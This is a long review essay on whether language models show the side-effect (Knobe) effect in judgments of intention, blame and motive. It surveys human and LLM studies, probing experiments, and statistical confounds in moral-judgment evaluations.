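In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and made a second version of each, with a small change in wording that greatly changed the meaning. After exclusions, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and Centaur rated both sets ten times. Both people and models received a warning that strange words were not errors.

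| Rater | Mean change after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In one item, someone cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing one letter made the purpose "to shave him", and people's mean rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. In another item, someone worked on a campaign to release prisoners. When the prisoners were described as rightfully instead of wrongfully convicted, people's ratings fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 3.8.

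The experiment is a limited guide to the side-effect effect because it measured ethical ratings rather than attributions of intention, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. Several reworded items, such as blocking one's wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens", are so odd that it is unclear how anyone should rate them. People also seem to have overlooked some changes, since their mean rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was 1.76. Rewording changed the ratings of Llama and Centaur considerably more than those of the GPT models. For Llama and Centaur, the correlation between original and reworded ratings did not differ reliably from people's after correction for multiple tests, but a further analysis found that rewording affected these models differently from people.

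When a model overlooks the change between two versions of a story, the direction of the error depends on the comparison. If one version describes harm and the other help, the measured gap is too small. The three models that completely separated the two versions of the chairman story must have registered the words "harm" and "help". If the experimenter instead compares foreseen harm with harm that the agent set out to cause, the same oversight can make the side-effect effect look too large. A model may call both harms fully intentional because the badness of the outcome outweighs the agent's purpose, which would be an extreme side-effect effect, or because it reacted to the harm and missed the few words that stated the purpose, as GPT-4o-mini may have done with the beard. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations only by asking separately what the agent was trying to do.

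### Repeating a published result

Familiar wording could also lead a model to repeat what people said about the original story. Schröder and colleagues suspect that models match human ratings closely on the original items because those items, or texts much like them, are in the training data. Huang likewise considers it plausible that his dilemmas were in the models' training data. Neither experiment separates recall from other explanations. GPT-4o-mini could have condemned the shaving because it had been trained on the published item or because cutting off an elder's beard usually sounds like an insult.

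An experimenter can test whether a model is recalling Knobe's result by writing a new story with the same structure but a setting and side effect that no published study has used. If the model is only repeating the result, the gap between its answers to the harm and help versions should appear in the chairman story and shrink or disappear in the new one. If it applies a general rule about harm and help, the gap should appear in both stories.

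A smaller gap in the new story does not prove recall, though, because people's answers also depend on the content, as the smaller human gap for the dress-code story shows. The new story therefore needs human ratings as well, and the relevant quantity is

(Δ<sub>chairman</sub> − Δ<sub>new</sub>) for the model − (Δ<sub>chairman</sub> − Δ<sub>new</sub>) for people

People's gap fell from 67 points in the chairman story to 29 in the dress code story, a drop of 38. If a model's gap fell from 100 points to 60, its drop would be only 2 points larger, and the model would have shown no sign of recall. Several new stories are better than one, since a single story may be unusual.

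A complementary test keeps most of Knobe's wording but changes the story's structure. For example, the chairman could start the program *in order to* help the environment, which makes the help clearly intentional. A model that repeats the published answer for the help case would still say that he didn't help intentionally. A model that overlooks small changes in any text would make the same mistake, so the test also needs a new story with the same change. If the model answers correctly there and fails only with the chairman, recall is the more likely cause.

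Of the experiments described so far, the one by Raimondi and colleagues comes closest to a new-story test. Their finetuned models all showed the asymmetry in stories far less famous than Knobe's, so the asymmetry in language models is probably not just the result of memorizing the chairman story. But the stories come from research published in 2015, so the models' training data may have included some of them, and the experiment did not include the chairman story for comparison.

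### What a replication or a failure has to show

A replication counts as evidence about intention only if the scored question was about intention. It should include the mean for each condition and the spread of the answers. The difference between the means should also persist when the options are reordered and when the question is reversed, and it should appear in stories that are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Almeida and colleagues collected uniform answers to a question about intention, but those answers do not cover other option orders or other side-effect stories.

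Concluding that a model doesn't show the side-effect effect requires different evidence. The answers must leave room for a difference between the two versions, which they don't if a general tendency to answer "no" has made nearly all of them "no" in both. The model must also have recognized that one outcome was harmful and the other helpful, which a separate question can establish. If the answers never varied, the report has to give the constant answer for each version, since "always yes" to both and "always yes" to only one are opposite findings. The missing value for Llama at a temperature of 0.1 comes without those answers, so it is not evidence that the effect was absent.

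## Asking about intention, knowledge or motive instead of "intentionally"

Nearly all these tests score a question that contains the word "intentionally", so an obvious remedy is to ask instead whether the chairman knew about the harm, decided on it, intended it or wanted it. Ideally, the answers would then depend on the facts of the story, not on whether the outcome is good or bad. Research on people gives this approach some support, but the harm–help gap also appears with most of the replacement words.

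### A choice between "knowingly" and "intentionally"

*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) provides the best evidence that asking a different question removes the effect. In the first four of its six studies, people judged an outcome more intentional the more the agent wanted it, for both moral and nonmoral actions. In Studies 5 and 6, people chose among several descriptions of what the agent had done. They rarely chose "intentionally" for a harmful side effect, and they distinguished causing it intentionally from causing it knowingly.

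*The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Cova's review of this research, reports what happened when people chose the most accurate description of the chairman's action. Given the options that he harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully, 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally". Guglielmo's *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015) reports an identical pattern for the help version. By this measure the harm–help gap almost disappears, and Knobe's 82% would be a product of his yes/no question, which didn't let people choose a more accurate word.

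Cova doubts the measure because people rarely chose "intentionally" even in his version of the story, where harming the environment was the chairman's *means* of making a profit. Most philosophical accounts would call that harm intentional, so a low figure for a side effect proves little. His test case is open to dispute, since he and Hichem Naar had earlier found that judgments about means also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. A story in which the harm is the chairman's goal would be a safer test.

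The likely problem is that respondents have to pick one description when more than one may be true. The vice-president tells the chairman about the harm, so "knowingly" is the easiest description to defend from the text. A respondent who picks it may still think the chairman acted intentionally.

*Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, by Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, replies to Lindauer and Southwood with a ranking study that fits this explanation. Two of the statements held the chairman responsible, and both said that he had harmed the environment knowingly. About 66% of people ranked "intentionally, and knowingly" above "not intentionally, but knowingly". Apparently many people think "knowingly" is the best single word but still accept "intentionally" as true.

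A language model could produce the same pair of results. It might choose "knowingly" for both versions when asked to pick the best description, which gives a gap of zero. The same model might show a gap of 100 points on a yes/no question about "intentionally", so the zero would not show that it ignores valence when it judges intention. Before using the multiple-choice question, an experimenter should check that the model picks "intentionally" or "purposefully" when the agent sets out to cause the harm.

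There is still a good reason to look for a word other than "intentionally". *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) reports four experiments in which people took the question about intention literally when the side effect was helpful but not when it was harmful. If this is right, respondents may be answering different questions even when both versions use the same wording.

### The gap with other verbs

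Pettit and Knobe (2009) found similar asymmetries for several other words. As Cova and Guglielmo describe the results, people were more likely to say that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment than that he "decided" to help it, and "in favor of", "desired" and "advocated" followed the same pattern. Guglielmo cites other researchers who found the asymmetry for "intended". Beebe and Buckwalter (2010) found it even for "knew", although the vice-president informs the chairman just as plainly in both versions.

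Pettit and Knobe compare these words to "cold". Coffee at 20°C is cold, but beer at the same temperature is not, because we expect coffee to be warmer. Similarly, people judge the chairman's indifference against the default attitudes described earlier, so it counts as favoring the harm but not the help. The explanation fits "in favor of" and "desired" well, since they describe attitudes that come in degrees. It fits "knew" less well, because knowing about an outcome is not an attitude for or against it.

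Guglielmo instead proposes that readers infer different attitudes from the same professed indifference. When he and Malle made the harming chairman less welcoming of the harm and the helping chairman more welcoming of the benefit, people judged the two outcomes equally intentional. Attitude also matters in a story by Mele and Cushman, which Cova discusses. A woman fills in a pond to prevent a mosquito infestation, knowing and deeply regretting that this will sadden the children who play there. Most people said that she did not make the children sad intentionally.

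On Guglielmo's account, people who say the chairman favored the harm may be drawing a reasonable inference. Their answers are still a poor measure of his stated intent, which is the same in both versions. Replacing "intentionally" with "in favor of", "desired" or "intended" could shrink the confound, and a gap of 10 points would be much better than the 83 in the German survey. But the remaining gap may still be large, so an experimenter has to measure it for each word.

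Knowledge seems the safest thing to ask about, because the story makes clear what the chairman knew. Philosophers disagree about whether the correct harm–help gap for "intentionally" is zero, but the correct gap for "knew" is clearly zero. Any gap in the answers to a knowledge question therefore measures an influence other than what the story says he knew.

The same influence makes the question unreliable as a comprehension check. Suppose that 98% of respondents to the harm version answer that the chairman knew, but only 80% of respondents to the help version do. An experimenter who treats every "no" as careless reading would exclude 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. Some of those excluded may have understood the story and only found "knew" an odd word for a benefit that the chairman ignored. The two groups would then no longer be comparable, even if the experimenter had assigned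 people at random. A safer check is to ask whether the vice-president told the chairman about the effect on the environment, which requires no judgment about anyone's mind.

Beebe and Buckwalter's result is compatible with that of Guglielmo and Malle, whose respondents preferred "knowingly" equally in both versions, because the two questions measure different things. People can choose "knowingly" as the best of four descriptions for both the harm and the help and still agree more strongly that the chairman knew about the harm.

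These findings are all about people. The tests described so far of language models on the chairman story used questions about intention, blame and praise, so they do not show whether the models' gap extends to "knew" or "decided".

### Motives in a story about a whistleblower

A question about motive is further from "intentionally", because it concerns what the agent was trying to achieve. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) put such questions to several current models. In their story, which Brotzeller and colleagues had already given to people in Germany, Dr Bauer learns that another physician, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for services she never provided. Depending on the version, he then tells no one, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

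Respondents rated twelve statements about his motives from 1 to 6, three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The statements about intent to harm were that he wanted to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad. Wu and Shi used the finetuned version of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). Each model answered as 200 simulated members of the German public for every version of the ending. The human ratings came from samples of 125 and 742 people.

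Gemma's ratings of intent to harm were between 0.47 and 0.97 points below people's, depending on whom Dr Bauer told. When he reported the fraud, the Claude models' ratings were between 0.08 and 1.71 points below people's. All five models also rated him as less self-interested and more concerned for others than people did. A general tendency to rate him favourably does not explain this, because when he stayed silent, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including the two good ones.

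Finetuned models in 2023 called the chairman's harm intentional even more uniformly than people do, whereas the newer models here attribute less malice than people do. The comparison is loose because the models and stories differ, but the two results are compatible. A respondent can believe that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deny that he wanted to harm it. Each model also had to answer as a particular person would, so a low rating may reflect a poor prediction of what people say rather than the model's usual judgment of Dr Bauer.

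Respondents who rate a list of motives have to consider malice, because it is on the list. Wu and Shi therefore also used a similar story in which an insurance employee, Stephan, learns that colleagues have misled customers. In the original study, 201 people explained in their own words why he acted that way. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending of the story. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, classified all the answers without being told which came from people.

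Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people, depending on the ending, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. In Gemma's completions, the share was 0% to 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair instead, it was 0% to 7%, so extra background alone did not cause the increase.

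The model can therefore attribute malice, but it seldom does so unless the story supplies a reason. The comparison with people is less certain. Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion, which would lose a second motive mentioned later, and no people read the version with the grudge, so there is no human figure to compare with the 93%. Still, a single sentence about an old quarrel in a vignette can change the motive that a model names, even when the experimenter meant it as background.

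### What the model represents and what it reports

Gemma's low ratings of malice could mean that its internal state represents little malice. They could also mean that it represents more malice than its answers express, perhaps because finetuning discouraged accusations against people who report fraud. To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and Shi compared Gemma's answers with its internal state just before it answered.

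They used linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state to estimate whether some property is present. They trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events, with four versions of each event that differ in motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that a neighbor keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does so because the lease forbids pets, the dog is alone all day, he wants the neighbor's larger flat, or he wants to get the neighbor into trouble after an argument. The rest of the text stays the same, so a probe can distinguish the versions only by the motive.

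For the model's answer, Wu and Shi took the probability of each digit from 1 to 6 and calculated the mean rating

*R* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *k* *p*<sub>k</sub>

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the digit *k*. A rating and a probe score have different units, so they converted both to a common scale. For the rating, this is

expressed reading = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

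*R*<sub>1</sub> is the mean rating for the training texts that state the motive, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the mean for those that state the opposite. Wu and Shi paired intent to harm with duty, and self-interest with concern for others. The internal reading uses the same formula with probe scores in place of ratings. If the expressed reading is higher than the internal one, it means that the model's output shows more of a motive than the probe detects. A lower expressed reading suggests that the output leaves out something the model represents internally.

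| Motive | Internal, told compliance | Expressed, told compliance | Internal, told authorities | Expressed, told authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For the two good motives, the expressed reading is well above the internal one. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer's duty higher than that of people in the training texts who explicitly act from duty. For the two bad motives, both readings are near zero and do not differ by a statistically significant amount. Wu and Shi conclude that the model adds virtue when it answers, whereas malice is already missing from the internal state that the probes measure.

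The conclusion about virtue is firmer because it held under all three ways of setting the zero point. For intent to harm, the expressed reading was 0.12 and 0.15 below the internal one, with 95% intervals from −0.12 to 0.06 and from −0.15 to 0.06. Each estimate lies at the lower edge of its interval, so nearly all of the resampled datasets gave a higher value than the real data. Such intervals are weak evidence against a small amount of suppression. The two reference points on the rating scale were 2.3 to 2.7 points apart, so this shortfall equals about 0.3 to 0.4 rating points, which is a good part of the difference between Gemma and people.

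The probe for intent to harm can detect malice that a story only implies. A sentence giving Dr Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed one by 0.20. The probe for self-interest did worse. When a new sentence made the two physicians rivals for a job, the expressed reading of self-interest rose by 0.50 but the internal one by only 0.03. A low internal reading of self-interest may therefore mean only that the probe missed it.

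Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal state directly, by adding part of the average difference between its states for texts that state a motive and texts that state the opposite. Pushing Gemma towards intent to harm raised its ratings of that motive to the human level and its ratings of self-interest almost to the human level. Pushing it towards self-interest had much the same effect on ratings of intent to harm. Each added difference therefore seems to capture something that bad motives share, as well as the particular motive. In any test that relies on motive questions, the badness of an agent's conduct could still influence the rating of a specific motive.

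They also compared Gemma with its base model, but drew no conclusion about the effect of finetuning. The base model's ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite were only about half a point apart, too small a difference for a meaningful comparison. The comparison of base and finetuned models on the side-effect stories lacked this kind of check.

None of this confirms or refutes the Knobe effect in language models. Wu and Shi asked why Dr Bauer reported the fraud, which is his main action. The story also contains a possible foreseen side effect, the damage to Dr Schmitt's career, but they did not ask whether he caused it intentionally. A model could rate his wish to harm her near the bottom of the scale and still say that he damaged her career intentionally.

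The results show that how harsh or charitable a model appears depends on which mental state the question names, which is a reason to ask about more than one in the same test. Wu and Shi's method could also help explain models' answers about the chairman. If a model called the harm intentional while its internal and expressed attributions of a wish to harm both stayed near zero, its answer would be unlikely to rest on an inferred desire, which is how Guglielmo and Malle explain the effect in people.

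## How the effect distorts evaluations that vary intent through wording

Many evaluations of moral judgment keep a story almost fixed and change only the few words that state the agent's purpose. Suppose Ana switches off a laboratory freezer and a colleague's samples spoil. She may do it to spoil them, to save electricity while knowing they will spoil, or to save electricity with no way of knowing that the freezer holds anything. The samples are equally ruined in each version, but the loss is her goal in the first, a foreseen side effect in the second, and an accident in the third. The experimenter asks a model how much blame Ana deserves, or whether her action was permissible, and interprets the change in the rating as sensitivity to intent.

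Changing the wording from purposed to accidental changes both what Ana wants and what she knows, so only the comparison of purposed with foreseen isolates her purpose. The side-effect effect interferes with this comparison because people and several finetuned models rate a foreseen harm almost as if the agent had aimed at it.

### An early example and its estimator

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 62 moral dilemmas from four cognitive science papers. Two experts labeled each story on five factors: whether the harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, whether the agent used personal force, whether the agent also benefited, and whether the agent acted on the source of the danger or on its potential victims. For each story, 25 people said whether the action was morally permissible. In one, an explosives expert drops a cinderblock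 on a teenager who is about to set off a charge by accident. This kills the teenager but saves the expert and a crowd of spectators. The death is a means, and 72% of people called the action permissible.

To measure how much a factor matters, Nie and colleagues used the average marginal component effect, which is a difference between two means:

*E*<sub>j</sub> = mean(*Y* | *T*<sub>j</sub> = 1) − mean(*Y* | *T*<sub>j</sub> = 0)

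*Y* is the answer to the permissibility question (1 for yes and 0 for no, or a model's probability of yes). *T*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for stories with one label on factor *j*, such as "side effect", and 0 for stories with the other, such as "means". If people accepted harmful side effects 10 percentage points more often than harmful means, *E* would be 0.10. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but none of the models, which included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, showed a clear preference for side effects.

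The estimator doesn't justify reading this as indifference to intent. Researchers who use it normally assign the attributes at random, so that the two groups of stories differ only by chance in everything else. In *MoCa*, the attributes came with the stories. If the stories with harm as a means also involved more deaths or more personal force, *E* would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of harm being a means.

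The models may also have missed the distinction. Nie and colleagues gave an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, a few labeled examples and asked it to label the other stories. Averaged over all five factors, it got 70.9% of the moral labels right, compared with about half for guessing between two labels. A model that often fails to identify whether a harm is a means will show a weak preference, even if the difference affects its judgments whenever it identifies the harm correctly.

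### What the comparison measures

A simple model of the rating shows what goes wrong when outcomes also differ in valence:

rating = *a* + *bP* + *cH* + *dPH*

*P* is 1 if the story says that the agent aimed at the outcome and 0 if the agent merely foresaw it. *H* is 1 if the outcome is harmful and 0 if it is helpful. The four possible stories then have these ratings:

| | Helpful outcome | Harmful outcome |
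|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | *a* | *a* + *c* |
| Purposed | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* |

If the rating is of intention, *c* is the harm–help gap Δ, since it separates a foreseen harm from a foreseen help. The effect of stated purpose is *b* for helpful outcomes and *b* + *d* for harmful ones. Now suppose that an experimenter contrasts a villain who sets out to do harm with someone who does good without aiming at it. The difference between the ratings is

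(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) − *a* = *b* + *c* + *d*

The experimenter wanted to measure *b*, but the result also includes the side-effect effect and the interaction. Invented ratings for two models, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how serious this can be.

| Invented model | Foreseen help | Purposed help | Foreseen harm | Purposed harm | Purposed harm − foreseen help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to purpose and valence | 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
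| Responds to valence only | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

In the upper row, *b* is 5, *c* is 4 and *d* is −2. In the lower row, *b* and *d* are zero and *c* is 7. Both models score 7 for "sensitivity to intent", though the one in the lower row ignores the stated purpose.

The opposite pairing hides real sensitivity to purpose. Comparing someone who sets out to help with someone who knowingly does harm gives a difference of *b* − *c*. The model that responds to purpose scores only 1, and with a slightly larger *c* it would appear to rate outcomes people aim for as *less* intentional than outcomes they only foresee. *c* could well exceed *b*, since changing the valence alone moved the German public's answers by 83 percentage points.

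Most evaluations average over many stories, in which harm and purpose may go together only part of the time. If a share *h*<sub>1</sub> of the purposed outcomes and a share *h*<sub>0</sub> of the foreseen outcomes are harmful, the difference in means is

*b* + *c*(*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>) + *dh*<sub>1</sub>

The term with *c* disappears when the shares are equal. In *MoCa* both shares are practically 1, because all the dilemmas involve harm to someone, so the harm–help gap itself can't have produced its result. A milder form of the problem remains if the harms are more severe in one group than in the other, and the group averages alone can't rule that out.

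For ratings of blame or permissibility, *c* has a different meaning, because blaming Ana more for spoiling samples than for preserving them is not a bias. The experimenter makes the error by attributing to intent a difference that comes from the outcome. The side-effect effect may add to *c* if the model also blames an agent more for harm it regards as intentional.

A recent dataset illustrates the problem for good outcomes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. In 269 of the scenarios, they made the benefit of breaking the rule explicit, with phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life", and compared each new version with its original. They also tested two other kinds of change. Across all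 three, most shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the option that breaks the rule.

A phrase that begins with "to prevent" gives the agent a purpose and also tells the reader about a good outcome. The shift is therefore a sum of the same form as *b* + *c* + *d*, with benefit in place of harm. Sauter and Schirmer interpret it as a response to outcomes and don't claim to have varied intent, so they don't make the error, but anyone who reused their numbers to show that models respond to good intentions would. Separating the terms would require a version in which the same lives are saved but the agent acts for another reason.

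### No room at the top of the scale

Using equally harmful outcomes removes *c* from the comparison, but the side-effect effect can still distort it by pushing the rating of a foreseen harm close to the maximum. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, finetuned gemma-2-9b gave foreseen harm an average intention rating of 9.92 out of 10. If the stories had said that the agents *wanted* the harm, the rating could have risen by at most 0.08. Foreseen help averaged 6.09, so saying that the agents wanted to help could have raised that rating by up to 3.91.

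Suppose the model gave every purposed outcome a 10. Then *b* would be 3.91 and *d* would be −3.83, which exactly cancels the harm–help gap. An experimenter who tested only harms would report that purpose hardly affects the model's ratings, and one who tested only helps would report a large effect. The estimate of *d* would seem to show that purpose matters only for good deeds, but it could just as well be a property of the scale. All the actual stories described foreseen side effects, so these figures are limits on what a test could find and don't show how the model would rate a purposed harm.

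With a yes/no question, the effect can leave the share of yes answers no room to rise when the wording adds intent. In 2023, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the chairman's harm intentional in every valid answer, so their share couldn't have been higher even if the story had said he wanted to damage the environment. Among the German public, the share could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points.

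Permissibility ratings have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. A model that rates killing one person to save five as impermissible may do so whether the death is a means or a side effect. There is some sign of this in *MoCa*. Nie and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for answers that differed from people's, and found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude tended to recommend the same choice, usually a passive one, whatever the circumstances, though they warn that they looked at only a few cases. If the pattern is general, it could explain why the models showed no preference for side effects, even if they are not indifferent to intent. People's answers did have room to shift in either direction, since for 29 of the 62 stories between 40% and 60% of people said yes.

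Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) expected this difficulty in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They had GPT-4 fill in templates that vary whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. In one story, an architect renovates a park, and residents temporarily lose a place they love. Earlier work had suggested that severe harm overshadows other influences on judgment, so the main experiment used only mild harms, paired with mild benefits. The 100 human participants rated harm as more intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect (estimated difference 0.19, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.27).

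Even when the harms were mild, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 often gave the lowest possible rating, or a neutral answer that amounted to a refusal, when asked whether the agent had intended the bad outcome. Fränken and colleagues think this lack of variation explains why the models' intention ratings correlated less well with people's than their permissibility ratings did. Both models still rated intention higher when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, but so many ratings at the bottom of the scale would make the measured difference too small.

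### When "Was it intentional?" serves as a check

Experimenters often include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether respondents noticed what the experimenter changed. When a story varies the agent's purpose, an obvious check is to ask whether the agent brought about the outcome intentionally. Respondents are expected to say yes if the agent aimed at the outcome and no if the agent only foresaw it, but their answers can also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad, even when the agent's purpose stays the same.

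A respondent can fail the check despite understanding everything. In the German survey, 90.5% of those who read about the foreseen harm would have failed it, compared with 7.5% of those who read about the foreseen help. The problem extends beyond the chairman story to the other experiment in Knobe's paper, in which 42 people read a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers. Liu and colleagues, who rebuilt both experiments for language models, report that in Knobe's study 77% of those who read the harm version called the outcome intentional, compared with 30% of those who read the help version.

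Excluding everyone who judged the harm intentional would distort the comparison further. The 110 Germans who denied that the harm was intentional gave the chairman an average of 3.70 points of blame, compared with 5.18 for the whole group. If researchers kept only those 110 and compared them with a group who had read about harm done on purpose, the difference in blame would grow by 1.48 points on a six-point scale, solely because of the exclusions.

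It is harder to notice when a model passes the check for the wrong reason. If an evaluation compares harm done on purpose with help that was only foreseen, a model that responds only to whether the outcome is good or bad will classify the harm as intentional and the help as not intentional, as the experimenter hoped. The three models that divided the chairman stories perfectly in 2023 gave this pattern of answers even though the stated purpose was the same in both versions. A model can therefore score perfectly on this check without using information about purpose.

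The results of Franken's group show that the answer also depends on the story and the exact question. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 always called the chairman's harm intentional, yet versions of the same models often gave the lowest rating to harms such as Noor's, including harms that the story presented as a means. The difference could be due to the milder harms, the agents' not announcing their indifference, or the question, which was whether the agent had intended the outcome. Answers to the intention question are therefore not safe grounds for concluding that the models mistook a side effect for a goal in the chairman's case or missed a means in Noor's.

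### Adjusting for the model's own intention rating

Statistical control may not remove the side-effect effect from an evaluation. An experimenter might have the model rate both intention and blame, then try to separate the influence of the outcome from that of intent by estimating how much the outcome affects blame while holding the intention rating constant. But the outcome also changes the intention rating, so part of its effect on blame may pass through that rating, which would make the rating a mediator. The estimate would then leave out that part of the effect.

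Let *H* again be 1 for harm and 0 for help. The stated purpose is the same in both versions. *M* is the intention rating and *Y* is the blame rating.

*M* = *m*<sub>0</sub> + *αH* + error

*Y* = *y*<sub>0</sub> + *γH* + *βM* + error

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total effect of the outcome on blame:

total effect = *γ* + *αβ*

The adjusted analysis reports *γ* but omits *αβ*. Suppose, hypothetically, that harm raises the intention rating by 6 points, each point of intention adds 0.5 points of blame, and harm directly adds another 4 points of blame. Harm then raises blame by 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 points, but its effect appears to be only 4 points after adjustment. The other 3 points look like a response to intent, even though the stated intent never changed.

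Adjustment also shrinks the effect of stated purpose when the experimenter varies it, because a stated purpose raises the intention rating and the analysis removes any effect that passes through that rating. And *γ* is correct only if nothing else influences both ratings. If a model's two ratings both rise when it treats a story as especially serious, holding one constant distorts the estimate for the other.

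The adjustment is impossible when the version of the story determines the intention answer, as it did for GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 on the chairman story. *M* and *H* were then the same variable, so any *γ* and *β* with the same sum would fit those data equally well.

The equations also assume that a point of intention adds the same blame in every case, which conflicts with a leading theory of how people assign blame. In the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, people who regard the conduct as intentional go on to consider the agent's reasons, while people who regard it as unintentional ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to. On this theory, a respondent who calls a foreseen harm intentional weighs different facts from one who calls it unintentional, and a single coefficient *β* can't represent that difference.

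### Where the effect does no damage

None of this matters if the harms are equally bad in both versions, the ratings stay off the ends of the scale, and the experimenter neither uses an intention question as a check nor adjusts for the answers. The difference between purposed and foreseen harm is then *b* + *d*, a fair measure of how much stated purpose affects judgments of harm. It doesn't measure the effect of purpose on judgments of good deeds, which is *b*. In the invented model that responds to purpose, the effect is 3 points for harms and 5 for good deeds.

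Fränken and colleagues come close to this design. They asked 80 people to rate how good or bad the outcomes were, and found no credible difference between stories where the harm was a means and stories where it was a side effect. Differences in how bad the harm seemed therefore probably don't explain their result.

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) achieve a similar balance by crossing the factors. For each of 23 dilemmas, their program generates every combination of harm as a means or a side effect, direct or indirect force, and personal gain or none. The model then chooses whether to act. Their analysis of these factors keeps the numbers of people on the two sides equal. When Llama-3.2-90B read the dilemmas as text, making the harm a means lowered the log odds that it would act by 0.42. If the model would otherwise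 act half the time, this lowers its rate to about 40%. When it saw the dilemmas as images, the log odds rose by 0.06, which is close to no change.

Yang and colleagues conclude that images weaken a model's sensitivity to whether harm is intended. A floor or ceiling effect probably doesn't explain this result for Llama, which chose to act in 30% to 35% of cases in a related test with images, so its rate could have risen or fallen. A ceiling effect is more plausible for LLaVA-v1.6-34B, which acted nearly every time it saw an image in that test. The rewording of the dilemmas could also have affected the results, because GPT-4.1-mini rewrote them to be more fluent and may have changed their tone along with the words about intent.

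Another recent evaluation varies a different kind of intention but holds valence constant, because every outcome is bad. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame someone deserves, with the answers none, low, medium and high. In one story, a general orders a strike on an abandoned building and lets a platoon leader choose which of two to hit. The platoon leader picks the one where he knows people are working, and a soldier who also knows this carries out the strike, which injures the workers. The outcome is the same for all three, so its severity can't explain why a model blames one more than another.

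Yu and colleagues explicitly define "intention" in this benchmark as performing the *action* deliberately. The platoon leader meant to order the strike, but nothing suggests that he wanted anyone hurt, so the injuries are a foreseen side effect. Yu and colleagues also shifted the internal states of five models along a direction associated with intention. In all five, doing this at some layers changed blame as attribution theory predicts. This result supports a claim about deliberate action, but it doesn't show whether the models distinguish an officer who accepts injuries from one who seeks them.

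Half of the benchmark's design, a subset of rewritten Reddit posts, is less controlled. Each post has a single target person, so deliberate conduct may come with worse outcomes. Human annotators also decided whether each of those people had acted intentionally, and how bad the outcome was may have influenced their labels, although a definition that concerns only the action makes this less likely. Yu and colleagues set the labels for the controlled stories themselves.

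None of the five evaluations used an intention question to exclude answers, and none adjusted blame or permissibility for a model's own intention rating. Their exposure to the other two errors varies.

| Evaluation | Purpose mixed with the outcome | Ceiling or floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Possible if severity differs between groups of stories; no direct evidence | Possible; some models seemed to give the same answer whatever the story |
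| Fränken and colleagues | Unlikely; people rated the harms as equally bad | Occurred in the models' intention ratings |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Certain if one reads the added phrase as a change of intent | Little sign; the shift was about as large in models that rarely broke rules as in others |
| Yang and colleagues | Unlikely, apart from possible changes in tone | Likely for LLaVA with images, unlikely for Llama |
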